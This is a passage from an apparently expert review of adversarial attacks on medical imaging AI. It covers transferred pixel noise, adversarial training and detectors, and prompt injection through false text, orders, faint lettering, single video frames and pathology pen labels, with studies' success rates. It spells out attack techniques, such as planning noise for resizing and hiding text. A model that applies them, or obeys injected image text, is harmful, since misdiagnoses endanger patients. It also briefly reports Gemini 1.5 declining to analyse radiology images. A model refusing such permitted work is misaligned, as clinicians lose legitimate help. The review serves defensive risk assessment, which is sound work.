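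In *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025) used 18 images of confirmed cancers, three from each of six kinds of imaging. When they had full access to MedGemma, their attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. They then computed noise on three openly available models, including BiomedCLIP, and transferred it.

| Target | Success of transferred noise |
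|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44% |
| MedGemma | 37% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 17% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6% |

Eighteen cases are too few to rank the models. The commercial models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer versions. The drop in the attack's success rate on MedGemma from over 80% to 37% is more informative, because it shows how much less effective the noise was when the attacker made it without using MedGemma itself. A model that resisted noise did not necessarily resist other attacks. Injected instructions succeeded against Claude 4.1 Opus 69% of the time, four times as often as noise.

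*When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) describes MedFocusLeak, the most elaborate transfer attack on medical VLMs. Software outlines the diseased area, which the attack leaves untouched, and adds noise of up to 16 grey steps to ten squares of the background. The researchers used four versions of CLIP to compute noise that makes the background's encoding resemble that of an image with a false diagnosis written on it. They also designed the noise to draw the model's attention away from the lesion and towards the altered background.

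In a test on 1,000 images, a language model graded how far the attack had changed the diagnosis in a believable way, from 0 to 1. The score was 0.79 for InternVL, an open model, and 0.48 for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because these are grades, 0.48 does not mean that 48% of diagnoses changed. The researchers describe the full method as altering text as well as the image. When only the image was altered, Gemini's score was 0.26 instead of 0.46, and the lower figure is the better guide to what an attacker can do with pixels alone. The researchers also overstate their improvement on earlier attacks. They claim nearly twice the combined score of the best rival on GPT-5, but their results table shows 0.40 against 0.33.

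It is unclear whether clinicians would overlook this noise. Ghosh and colleagues measured similarity mainly with an image encoder, which does not respond to noise as human vision does. They acknowledge that earlier transfer attacks leave visible marks on greyscale images. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that noise became visible only above 33 grey steps, but they tested this with only one doctor and three pieces of stained tissue. Noise is probably easier to see against the smooth black background of an X-ray than in the fine detail of stained tissue.

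### Disturbing an answer and choosing one

For an attacker, causing random errors is easier than getting a particular sentence into the report. Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, measured the two separately, using non-medical images. They picked target phrases such as a web address, computed noise of up to 16 grey steps meant to make four open VLMs produce them, and compared 6,615 pairs of answers to clean and altered images. The noise changed the wording of the answer in 66.4% of pairs, and a separate language model acting as judge found a substantial change in 46.6%. Text related to the target phrase appeared in only 50 answers (0.76% of pairs), and the exact phrase appeared in two.

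The average was 66.4% because one model, BLIP-2, accounted for a third of the pairs and never changed its answer, while the others changed theirs at least 99% of the time. Liu and Lao offered several possible explanations for BLIP-2's resistance, including its lower input resolution, but had not tested them. Most of the rare successes involved screenshots and documents, where a web address would not look out of place.

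The success rate was low partly because Liu and Lao passed the noise through a ready-made program that hides it in ordinary photographs, which blurred the message. They cite earlier work in which researchers with full access to a model made it produce a chosen web address with changes of a single grey step. The 0.76% figure is therefore evidence about transferring a precise message with little effort, not a limit on what an attacker with full access to the model can do.

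The distinction between causing any error and causing a chosen one matters less to a hospital when the model has few possible answers. A pneumothorax detector can only answer yes or no, so any error on a patient with a pneumothorax is a missed diagnosis, which is what a saboteur would want. A VLM that writes reports can go wrong in many ways, some of them obvious to the reader. Written text would be a more direct way than noise to make it state a particular false diagnosis.

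### When the attacker lacks the model

Hospitals rarely publish their models, which makes attacks less likely to succeed. In Shiroshima and Takemoto's experiments, losing direct access to MedGemma more than halved the attack's success rate. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tested Square, an attack that needs only the model's scores. At ε = 0.0015, it succeeded on 24% of tiles for the ResNet, compared with 50% for PGD.

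Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, investigated why noise often transfers poorly between VLMs with different image encoders. They marked the 20% of each image that mattered most to each model, then measured the overlap between two models by dividing the area marked for both by the area marked for either. Two random selections would score about 0.11. One version of CLIP scored 0.16 against SigLIP, a similar encoder, and 0.11 against LLaVA, a complete VLM. The models relied on largely different parts of the picture, so noise aimed at one often missed what the other was using. The team then built an attack that concentrates on regions that match a written description of the image, and it transferred better than earlier methods. So poor transfer is a limit of particular attacks, which attackers can improve.

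Keeping a model secret therefore lowers the risk but does not remove it, and a product built on public weights such as MedGemma's is only partly secret. A hospital should ask which model a product contains, whether outsiders can submit unlimited images, and whether the product returns numerical scores. Removing the scores and limiting submissions would make query attacks harder, but would not protect against noise that someone computed elsewhere.

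### What rounding, resizing and compression remove

Very faint noise is lost when an image is saved as an 8-bit file, as the kidney-cancer experiment illustrates. But many X-ray and CT files have at least 12 bits per pixel, which gives at least 4,096 brightness levels instead of 256. A change of 0.0015 is about six steps on a 12-bit scale, so it would remain in the file. It would also reach the model unless the software first reduced the image to 8 bits. Most of the stronger attacks described above use changes of several 8-bit steps, which rounding does not erase.

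Resizing an image offers less protection against an attacker who plans for it. Suppose software shrinks an X-ray from 2,240 × 2,240 pixels to 224 × 224 by averaging blocks of 100 pixels. If each pixel in a block has independently moved up or down by four grey steps, the average typically moves by only 0.4. But an attacker who knows the model's input size can compute the noise for the small image, then raise or lower all 100 pixels in each block together, which moves the average by the full four steps. The query attack on MedGemma favoured smooth, gradual patterns of this general kind, which averaging weakens less than fine-grained noise.

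Compression and added noise have also weakened attacks without stopping them. Ghosh and colleagues protected their target models with random noise or ComDefend, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. The MedFocusLeak attack's score fell from 0.75 to about 0.51 on Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.68 to about 0.32 on BioMedLlama-Vision, a medical model. The attack had not been designed to withstand either defence, so an attacker who planned for them might do better.

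Wang and colleagues tested that possibility with a low-pass filter, which blurs the image to remove fine detail. The filter largely restored the pathology models' accuracy against the original pattern. They then computed a new pattern with the filter included in the calculation, keeping only changes that would survive blurring. The new pattern caused large drops in accuracy in all seven foundation models while the filter was running. An attack that takes the defence into account is called an adaptive attack, and any claimed defence should withstand one.

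Filtering also removes information that the diagnosis may depend on. Wang and colleagues judged the loss of resolution clinically unacceptable for microscope slides. *How Resilient Are Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis?* (Maliamanis, Apostolidis and Papakostas, 2022) tested the removal of fine detail from lung X-rays as an attack. The network DenseNet-201 was 82.7% accurate on moderately simplified images and 54.0% accurate when the researchers removed more detail. A vendor that adds a filter would at least have to retrain the model on filtered images and measure its accuracy again.

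### Adversarial training and its price

Adversarial training changes the model instead of the image. At each training step, the developer runs an attack such as PGD on the current version of the model and then adjusts the model to give the correct answer on the attacked images. In mathematical terms, the developer looks for parameters θ that minimise the average of

max L(h_θ(x + δ), y), over all δ with |δ_i| ≤ ε

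so the model learns from the worst change that the attack can find within the budget. If the attack takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times as many gradient calculations.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tested this on the kidney-cancer task, training against PGD with ε = 0.0015. The table gives the AUROC.

| Model and training | Clean | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.00075 | ε = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
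| ResNet, ordinary | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| ResNet, adversarial | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Transformer, ordinary | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Transformer, adversarial | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

Training method mattered more than network type. With adversarial training, the older ResNet did better under attack than either transformer. The training lowered scores on clean images by 0.006 for the ResNet and 0.020 for the transformer. On the stomach-cancer task, the ResNet's score dropped by 0.028 on clean images and still fell to 0.595 under the strongest attack.

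The protection did not extend much beyond the attack used in training. At ε = 0.1, five attacks succeeded on 43% to 72% of tiles for adversarially trained models, compared with 52% to 64% for ordinary ones. A sixth attack, AdvDrop, deletes fine detail instead of adding noise, and adversarial training made it more effective. It succeeded on 56% to 69% of tiles for the ordinary ResNet and 69% to 76% for the adversarially trained one. A vendor's claim of adversarial training is therefore of little use unless it also gives the type of attack and the value of ε.

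If attacks are rare, even a small loss of accuracy on clean images can outweigh the benefit of adversarial training. Suppose the training makes a model miss one more lesion in every 100 clean images, but prevents 50 misses in every 100 attacked images. Counting missed lesions alone, it does more harm than good unless attackers alter at least about 2% of all lesion images. Nobody knows how many they alter, but altering 2% of a large hospital's scans would be a very extensive attack. Adversarial training is easier to justify when software acts without a human reader, or when one altered result could trigger a large payment, because each successful attack does more harm.

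Some defences are designed to avoid retraining the model. Wang and colleagues tested robustness tokens, extra learned inputs that are supposed to stabilise a transformer, and trained a separate set for each model. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. Under attack, UNI2-h's accuracy rose only from 12.3% to 14.4%, while Prov-GigaPath's fell from 48.7% to 10.0%. A defence can therefore make a model easier to attack in a way that ordinary tests on clean images don't detect.

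### Detecting the noise

Software can often recognise computed noise more easily than people can. Ma and colleagues trained simple detectors on the internal signals of medical classifiers, and these separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. They attribute this to the noise covering the whole picture, whereas a lesion usually occupies a small area. The noise therefore also changes the network's response to healthy tissue, and the overall pattern of signals no longer resembles that of a normal image. MedFocusLeak alters only chosen parts of the background, so these results may not apply to it.

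The detector that Wang and colleagues built for their fixed pattern caught 99.78% of altered tissue squares and wrongly flagged 0.48% of clean ones. When attacks are rare, most of its alarms will be false. If 10 squares in 100,000 carry the pattern, the detector will probably find all 10, but it will also raise about 480 false alarms. A clean slide is more likely to be flagged than a clean square because it contains many squares. If software checks 100 squares per slide and their errors are independent, 38% of clean slides will trigger at least one alarm. Because the fixed pattern affects every square on an altered slide, the software could require many suspicious squares before flagging a slide, which would remove most of these false alarms.

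In principle, attackers can also adapt to a detector by adding its output to the loss and searching for noise that fools the model without being detected. Ma and colleagues turned to detection because newer attacks had partly or wholly defeated most earlier defences, and detectors need the same scrutiny. Before relying on a detector, a hospital should ask the vendor how often it caught attackers who knew how it worked, and how many false alarms it raised on the hospital's own clean images.

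An alarm is useful only if staff have another way to check the image. Wang and colleagues propose scanning the glass slide again. If the new scan passes, the first one probably changed after capture. If it fails too, scanning a known clean slide shows whether the fault lies with the scanner or with the patient's slide. Repeating an X-ray would expose the patient to more radiation, so radiology staff would do better to compare the suspect file with the copy on the machine that took it. If the pixels differ and routine processing doesn't explain it, staff have found the tampering without needing to know how the attacker computed the noise.

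## Judging the risk from text written into an image

An attacker can try to make a VLM report a particular false diagnosis by writing that diagnosis into the image. The attack exploits the model's ability to read text in images, which it needs to extract values from a scanned laboratory report or find the side marker on a radiograph.

### How a VLM processes text in a picture

A VLM's image encoder cuts the picture into small squares called patches. In LLaVA, an openly available family of VLMs that Westerhoff and colleagues tested, the encoder divides a picture of 336 × 336 pixels into 576 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, then repeatedly adjusts each vector based on the others. A patch may hold only part of a letter, but after several rounds its vector can carry information about the whole word. A connecting layer converts the vectors into tokens, the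 units that a language model processes, and the language model receives them in one sequence with the tokens from the user's question.

Inside the language model, each token gathers information from others through a calculation called attention. For token i, the result is

z_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j,  a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where q_i is a vector computed from token i, k_j and v_j are vectors computed from token j, and d is the length of q_i and k_j. The weight a_ij sets how much token j contributes, and the weights add up to 1. The sum includes tokens from the image and from the question alike, and the formula has no term for who supplied them. Developers can put markers around the image tokens, and training can reduce the influence of commands that appear between those markers. But this is a tendency that the model learned from examples, and the software does not enforce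 it, so it can fail on wording or images unlike those in the training data.

Encoders learn to read without being programmed to. Captions often repeat words visible in the picture, so reading probably helps an encoder match the two. How easily text misleads an encoder depends heavily on its training data. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ten encoders of the same design, each trained on a different collection of images and captions. When a misleading note lay beside an object, individual encoders identified the object in 68% to 92% of photographs.

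The language model matters too. All the LLaVA models in that study used the same encoder, yet the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters chose the object in about 58% of photographs and the 34-billion version in 85%. Switching to a more resistant encoder brought no clear improvement in a preliminary test. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the encoder alone how a VLM will respond to written text.

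### False statements and orders

A false statement written into an image gives the model bad evidence about the picture. An instruction, such as "call the organ healthy whatever the picture shows", changes the model's task instead.

A simplified calculation shows why a false statement does more harm when the picture is hard to interpret. Suppose a model adds evidence as log-odds, and the picture alone gives log-odds of 2 in favour of a tumour, or a probability of 88%. A false statement that subtracts 3 lowers the log-odds to −1 and the probability to 27%. If the tumour is obvious and the picture gives log-odds of 5 (99%), the same statement still leaves a probability of 88%. Real VLMs do not combine evidence this simply, and Zhang and colleagues argue that VLMs have no principled way to settle a conflict between picture and text.

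GPT-4o's results fit this pattern. In Westerhoff and colleagues' test, wrong words beside easily recognised everyday objects hardly affected it. In Clusmann and colleagues' oncology experiment, an order to call the organ healthy raised its lesion miss rate from 22% to 89%. The two teams used different versions of GPT-4o and different kinds of text, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the medical images' difficulty from the effect of using an order.

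Orders and false statements written into an image need different defences. A filter that searches for orders will miss a false statement. A model trained to disregard orders in images may miss it too, because a false diagnosis can look like the labels that clinicians add for good reasons. Orders are also sometimes easier for a reader to detect because the model may mention them in its answer, whereas a model that has accepted a false statement has no order to mention. When a model in Clusmann and colleagues' experiment reported no disease but added that it had ignored the lesion as instructed, the researchers counted the attack as a failure, since a reader would see that something was wrong.

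### Missed lesions

Clusmann and colleagues tested models on 18 images, each from a different patient with a confirmed and visually obvious cancer. They used three images of each of six kinds: liver CT, liver MRI, liver ultrasound, photographs of melanoma, endoscopy of the digestive tract and stained tissue under the microscope. The team asked each model to describe the image and fill in a short template. They put the injected instruction in the user's prompt, in the image itself or in another image shown just before it, and ran each combination three times. They had planned to include Gemini 1.5, but its safety restrictions prevented it from analysing radiology images.

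The table combines the three placements. The last column counts only lesions that the model found on clean images, on the assumption that it still missed the others under attack.

| Model | Lesion miss rate, clean | Lesion miss rate, attacked | Share of found lesions that the attack hid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 86% |
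| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 86% |

Clusmann and colleagues define attack success as the rise in the miss rate, which was 67% for GPT-4o and 51% for Reka Core. Of the lesions that each model could find without the attack, the attack hid about the same share. Reka Core's lower figure does not show greater resistance, because that model missed more lesions to begin with.

An instruction in the prompt or in the image itself did harm in almost every comparison, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least affected. An instruction in the preceding image did less harm. The attack raised the miss rate for every kind of image, by an average of 32 percentage points for ultrasound and endoscopy, 49 for MRI, 58 for CT and 61 for stained tissue. This ranking is of little use because there were only three images of each kind, and only the difference between ultrasound and CT was statistically significant. The paper's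 abstract reports 594 attacks, but the attacked answers behind the main results total 509.

### False alarms

Because all 18 images contained cancer, Clusmann and colleagues could not test whether text also makes a model report disease that is absent. Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026), in *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, examined this by asking ten VLMs, none of them clinically validated, to detect tumours in 600 brain MRI studies. When they placed a visible radiology report in the image, all ten models flagged every tumour-free scan, so specificity fell to zero. The median attack success rate was 0.97.

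These models performed poorly even without an attack. Their median specificity on clean images was 0.59, so a typical model called 41% of tumour-free scans abnormal. The rise in the false-positive rate from 41% to 100% is therefore a better guide to the harm than the success rate.

Zhang and colleagues tested both directions on the same task, using ten surgical clips with visible bleeding and ten without. They put a false status message in the corner of the video, worded as if it came from detection software. The table shows the share of correct answers.

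| Model | Bleeding, clean | Bleeding, text denies it | No bleeding, clean | No bleeding, text reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 77% | 90% | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 57% | 73% | 20% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 80% | 50% | 97% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 100% | 42% | 70% | 3% |

False reports of bleeding misled Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen 2.5-VL more than false denials did. The log-odds example would predict this, because both models were already less accurate on clips without bleeding. An attacker could use the same method to hide an emergency or to cause so many false alarms that a surgical team ignores the system. A hospital that tests only for missed lesions would overlook the false alarms.

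### Text that people may not notice

Two dark greys can look like the same black on a monitor, but the file stores them as different numbers, and the encoder receives those numbers. Faint text is a pixel perturbation that an attacker can make without a model. Lettering that differs from its background by ten grey steps in an 8-bit image uses a smaller perturbation budget than several of the noise attacks described earlier.

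Akbasli and colleagues tested text that human reviewers could not see. It raised the median false-positive rate from 41% to 84% and cut median accuracy from 0.69 to 0.43, with a median attack success rate of 0.57. The hidden text did much less harm than visible text, but reviewers could not have prevented that harm by looking at the image.

In Clusmann and colleagues' experiment, the effect of faint text depended on the model. Near-black lettering on a black background hid lesions from GPT-4o and Reka Core about as often as high-contrast lettering did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate was 58% with high-contrast lettering but 33% with faint lettering. Claude 3 Opus's fell from 69% to 14%, below its 35% miss rate on clean images. The faint text is unlikely to have improved Opus's diagnoses, so this result mainly shows how much the figures vary with only 18 images.

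Text can also escape notice by looking like a normal part of the image. Surgical screens already display equipment readouts, such as the gas flow during keyhole surgery, and Zhang and colleagues disguised their false message as one of these. GPT-o4-mini-high was right on 50% of bleeding clips whether the message was plain or disguised. Qwen 2.5-VL was right on 42% with the plain message and 58% with the disguised one. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped only from 100% to 93% with the disguised message, or two wrong answers in 30. The claim that disguised text caused clinically relevant harm in every model is therefore too strong. Red lettering a fifth of the size of the plain message was less effective than the plain message in all four models.

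Such disguises can also work in the physical world. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes SceneTAP, a method that matches the style and position of misleading text to its surroundings. The text still misled VLMs after the researchers printed it and photographed the result.

### How large the text must be

The model has to be able to read the text, and general research gives a rough idea of how large it must be. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) turned 1,000 harmful requests into pictures of black text on white, each 1,024 pixels square. They told four VLMs to follow the instructions in the picture and recorded how often each model complied. For comparison, they submitted the same requests as ordinary text.

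| Font size | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8 pixels | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| 10 pixels | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| 20 pixels | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary text | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |

Balakrishnan and colleagues found that compliance rose steeply as text size increased to about 10 pixels, then levelled off. Paul and colleagues found a similar threshold in contrastive encoders, where text 8 pixels high at the encoder's input had about 77% of the effect of text 20 pixels high. Text much larger than the threshold may add little, so an attacker could keep it small. The two measurements are not quite equivalent, because Balakrishnan and colleagues measured text size in the submitted picture, which a commercial service may resize before the encoder receives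 it.

The low rates for GPT-4o and Claude do not mean that these models are safe for medical images. Their developers train them to refuse harmful requests, and those refusals explain at least some of the difference between models. Such training would not obviously catch an order to describe a liver as healthy. The experiment also differs from a real injection because the user told the model to obey the picture, so it is better evidence of when VLMs can read text than of how often they will follow an attacker's instructions.

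An image filter that protects one model from embedded text may do little for another. Heavy blurring cut compliance from 18.0% to 0.7% for Claude, but only from 43.4% to 25.2% for Qwen3-VL. Rotating the text by 30 degrees roughly halved compliance for Claude and Mistral and had no effect on GPT-4o. Halving the contrast of the text made little difference to any of the four models, although text at half contrast is still easy for a person to read.

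A model that receives a higher-resolution picture can find smaller lesions, but it can also read smaller text. Smaller patches may have a similar effect. Westerhoff and colleagues compared two encoders trained on the same data. The one with 32-pixel patches chose the object over the written word in 75% of photographs, and the one with 16-pixel patches did so in 69%. Across all the encoders they tested, accuracy fell as the note took up more of the picture.

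### Brief and lasting text in video

In video, an attacker can also vary how long the text stays on screen. Zhang and colleagues tested four VLMs on 100 clips from operations and colonoscopies, most of them 30 seconds long, with tasks ranging from spotting a needle or a polyp to grading the surgeon's skill. They put a false message in the first frame only, the last frame only, the first half of the clip or the whole clip. In another version, they put a false statement in the question and left the video unchanged. The table shows average accuracy over three runs.

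| Model | Clean | First frame | Last frame | First half | Whole clip | False text in the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 71% | 73% | 54% | 50% | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 61% | 57% | 29% | 22% | 26% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 65% | 44% | 39% | 30% | 24% | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 39% | 59% | 26% | 16% | 21% |

Text in a single video frame reduced GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, although a surgeon would probably not see it, because a frame lasts only 0.04 seconds at 25 frames a second. VLMs often analyse only a sample of a video's frames, which may explain why one altered frame can have so much influence. If a model samples 30 frames from a 30-second clip and the altered frame is among them, the text is in one of the 30 frames the model receives, compared with one of 750 in the full clip.

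Extending the message from half the clip to the whole clip added 4 to 10 percentage points of harm, much less than extending it from one frame to half the clip. An intruder who can alter the video feed for 15 seconds can therefore cause most of the harm. Qwen 2.5-VL was far more sensitive to the first frame than to the last, so the timing of an attack also matters for some models.

### Whether a more careful prompt helps

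The easiest defence is to add a warning or a reminder to the model's instructions. Clusmann and colleagues added a sentence asking the model to keep to the highest ethical standards. This cut the share of successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, which was still higher than the 17% of lesions that the model missed on clean images. The added sentence did not significantly help Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core.

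The researchers also used a second copy of the same model as a supervisor. They gave it the image and the first copy's answer, and told it to look for malicious content and correct the answer if necessary. This did not solve the problem for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core, with or without the ethical reminder. Because the supervisor received the same image, it was also exposed to the injected instruction.

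Akbasli and colleagues tested a set of protective prompts, applied in several stages, against text that reviewers could not see. The median attack success rate fell from 0.57 to 0.44. Accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.56, recovering half of the accuracy lost to the attack. The false-positive rate fell from 84% to 67%, still well above the 41% on clean images. Three of the ten models still flagged every tumour-free scan.

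These partial results are consistent with how a VLM works. A protective prompt is added to the same token sequence as the injected text, and the attention formula gives it no automatic priority. Training may make some models respond to such prompts more reliably, which is how Clusmann and colleagues explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet's improvement. However, their experiment included no healthy images, so a prompt that made the model report disease more readily, even where there was none, would look like a successful defence.

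Asking a model to reason step by step had mixed effects. For the bleeding clips, Zhang and colleagues told each model to assess the fluid's colour, flow, source and quantity before reaching a conclusion. Under attack, this raised the share of correct answers from 42% to 67% for Qwen 2.5-VL and from 57% to 70% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 77%, and GPT-o4-mini-high fell from 50% to 37%. Each figure comes from ten clips and three runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

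The intermediate answers also became less accurate under attack, especially those about flow and quantity. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the text disrupts the model's perception of the scene, not just its final answer. That may be right, but a model's written reasoning is not a direct record of its calculations. A model already likely to answer "no bleeding" could generate observations to match. In either case, a proposed safeguard that looks for contradictions between the steps and the conclusion would miss false steps that agree with a false conclusion.

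### Newer models

Shiroshima and Takemoto repeated Clusmann and colleagues' basic experiment on newer models, using the same 18 images they had used in their own noise tests. Injected instructions succeeded 38% of the time against MedGemma, 48% against Claude 4 Sonnet, 57% against GPT-5 and 69% against Claude 4.1 Opus. Shiroshima and Takemoto suggest that medical training made MedGemma more resistant, but they tested only one medical model, and the gap between it and Claude 4 Sonnet is about two of the 18 cases. MedGemma may also simply be less responsive to instructions of any kind.

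The most recent evidence comes from Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, who used public websites to test three models released in 2026. They used 52 magnified skin photographs, half melanomas and half benign moles, with diagnoses confirmed under the microscope. They placed one small word in a corner of each photograph, stating the opposite of the true diagnosis. They asked each question three times and took the majority answer.

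| Model | Melanomas identified, clean | Moles identified, clean | All 52 lesions, with the false word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 of 26 | 17 of 26 | 0 correct |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 of 26 | 20 of 26 | 1 correct |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 26 | 26 of 26 | 0 correct |

The three models almost always followed the written word. But they did only slightly better than guessing on clean photographs, so they had little visual evidence to weigh against the word, and the result may not carry over to images they interpret well. The researchers also knew the true diagnosis when they chose each word. An attacker who did not know it could label every lesion benign. This would hide 16 melanomas that Claude Opus 4.7 had identified, but only four that Gemini 3.1 Pro had identified, because Gemini had already missed the other 22.

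A safety check that relies on repeated questions or on the model's stated confidence would have approved the wrong diagnoses. When asked the same question three times about a clean photograph, a model gave inconsistent answers in 15% to 25% of cases. With the false word in the image, it gave the same wrong answer all three times in at least 98% of cases. The models' average stated confidence stayed the same or rose, and their descriptions of other features, such as the lesion's place on the body, hardly changed.

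Placing the word in the file's metadata instead of the picture had nearly the same effect. This is harder to explain, because Güler and colleagues did not establish which metadata the websites pass to the models. They tested no defences.

These results don't show that newer models are safer. When the false text stayed on screen throughout Zhang and colleagues' videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 50% accurate, compared with 22% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later model, failed on every skin photograph with the false word. The tasks were too different to show whether resistance rose or fell between versions. Developers have since released successors to all three models that Güler and colleagues tested, and a hospital would need new results for whichever version it uses.

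### Applying the results to a hospital

The experiments are better evidence of whether these attacks are possible than of how often they would succeed in a hospital. Clusmann and colleagues used one slice from each CT or MRI scan, whereas a radiologist reads the whole stack and some VLMs accept many slices at once. Text on one slice out of 200 might have less effect, as text in one video frame did, but malware on the route to the PACS could add it to every slice. Zhang and colleagues' clips were also much shorter than real operations, lasting half a minute rather than hours.

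Small samples limit the precision of the figures. Clusmann and colleagues' results depend on 18 cancers, and each of Zhang and colleagues' bleeding tests depends on ten clips. Repeating a query three times shows whether a model answers consistently, but it does not add patients. Akbasli and colleagues' 600 studies provide much firmer evidence, but only for one yes-or-no question about brain MRI.

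Clusmann, Zhang, Güler, and Shiroshima and Takemoto tested general-purpose models, apart from MedGemma, and none of the four teams tested an authorised radiology product. A product that drafts chest X-ray reports might resist embedded orders better because it was trained for one narrow task, or it might be more vulnerable because its language model is smaller. The published success rates can't settle this, but a vendor can test it by adding false statements and orders to images with and without disease, then reporting both missed disease and false findings. The test can cover several text sizes and contrasts, measured after the product resizes the image.

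## Judging the risk from pen labels, ink and watermarks

Incidental labels are marks that mislead a model even when there is no attacker. They include the tumour stages and lymph-node counts that pathologists write on glass slides, violet ink on skin, and logos that software stamps in the corner of a scan. They have caused large errors in VLMs and in a melanoma classifier approved for sale in Europe, though for different reasons.

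### Labels on pathology slides

In a December 2024 preprint, *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues tested Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on tissue from 72 patients. Clusmann was also first author of the oncology experiment with deliberate instructions, but the text added in this study was the kind a laboratory produces in ordinary work.

Three of the four tasks used handwritten labels. On 14 slides of bowel cancer, the models had to name the tumour stage, meaning how far the cancer had grown into surrounding tissue. On 13 slides of lymph nodes from breast-cancer patients, they had to give the number of nodes containing cancer and the total number of nodes. On 15 slides of papillary thyroid cancer, they had to say whether the tumour had a mutation in the BRAF gene, in a RAS gene or in neither, which a pathologist can partly infer from the tissue's structure.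 The researchers made three versions of each picture: one without a label, one with a true label and one with a false label. They generated the handwriting on a computer and placed it on the emptiest part of the slide. A false stage or node count was at least two steps from the truth.

For the fourth task, the models chose the organ of origin from five options, using 15 slides of prostate cancer and 15 of ovarian cancer. Instead of handwriting, the researchers added the logo of an invented "National Prostate Cancer Center" or "National Ovarian Cancer Center". They showed each model every version three times, which produced 1,944 answers. They also repeated all the queries with a protective instruction, for a total of 3,888 answers.

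The table gives the share of correct answers with the original prompts.

| Task and label | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour stage, no label | 38% | 50% | 68% |
| Lymph nodes, no label | 31% | 36% | 23% |
| Mutation, no label | 60% | 93% | 38% |
| These three tasks, true label | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| These three tasks, false label | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Organ, no logo | 30% | 43% | 18% |
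| Organ, matching logo | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Organ, wrong logo | 9% | 7% | 0% |

Most of the scores on unlabelled slides were poor. GPT-4o did no better than guessing on the organ task, and Claude 3 Opus would have matched its 60% on mutations by answering "BRAF" every time, so it's unsurprising that a label often decided the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result on mutations is harder to explain this way, because it identified 93% of them on unlabelled slides but got every one wrong when the label was false.

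The researchers also told the models to flag any input that looked suspicious or contradictory. The models flagged falsely labelled slides significantly more often than unlabelled ones only on the mutation task. On the other tasks, a reader would usually have received a wrong answer with no warning that the label contradicted the tissue.

*NEJM AI* published the study in 2025 as *Incidental Prompt Injections on Vision-Language Models in Real-Life Histopathology*. *Potential weakness of popular AI models*, a summary from EKFZ for Digital Health, the Dresden institute that helped lead the work, describes the same pattern in the published version, with almost perfect answers when labels were true and almost no correct ones when they were false. heise online's *AI in medicine* names the same three models. Neither account gives the journal's exact percentages, so anyone citing a figure should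 take it from the journal article, not the preprint.

### An instruction to look only at the tissue

The protective instruction told each model to look only at the tissue and ignore labels and watermarks, which might be misleading. It had almost no effect. Across all four tasks, accuracy with false labels or logos stayed at zero for GPT-4o and did not change significantly for Claude 3 Opus (4.2% to 4.7%) or Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2.8% to 6.5%). The only statistically significant change was with true labels, where GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 91% to 100%, which suggests that it followed the labels more closely when told to ignore them.

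In the oncology experiment, a reminder about ethical standards made Claude 3.5 Sonnet considerably more resistant to injected orders. Clusmann and colleagues think such orders look more suspicious than labels do. An order to ignore an obvious tumour contradicts the image and raises an ethical concern, whereas a tumour stage in the margin is normal on a slide, and every stage on the list is a plausible answer. If they are right, safety training against malicious instructions will do little to protect models from being misled by ordinary labels.

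The experiment tested only general-purpose models from 2024, on 13 to 15 slides per cancer type. Güler and colleagues' results with skin photographs suggest that newer general-purpose models have the same weakness. EKFZ for Digital Health says models trained specifically on pathology are presumably less prone to it, but the study did not test any, and the Mainz group that co-led the study is developing one.

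### How often slides carry marks

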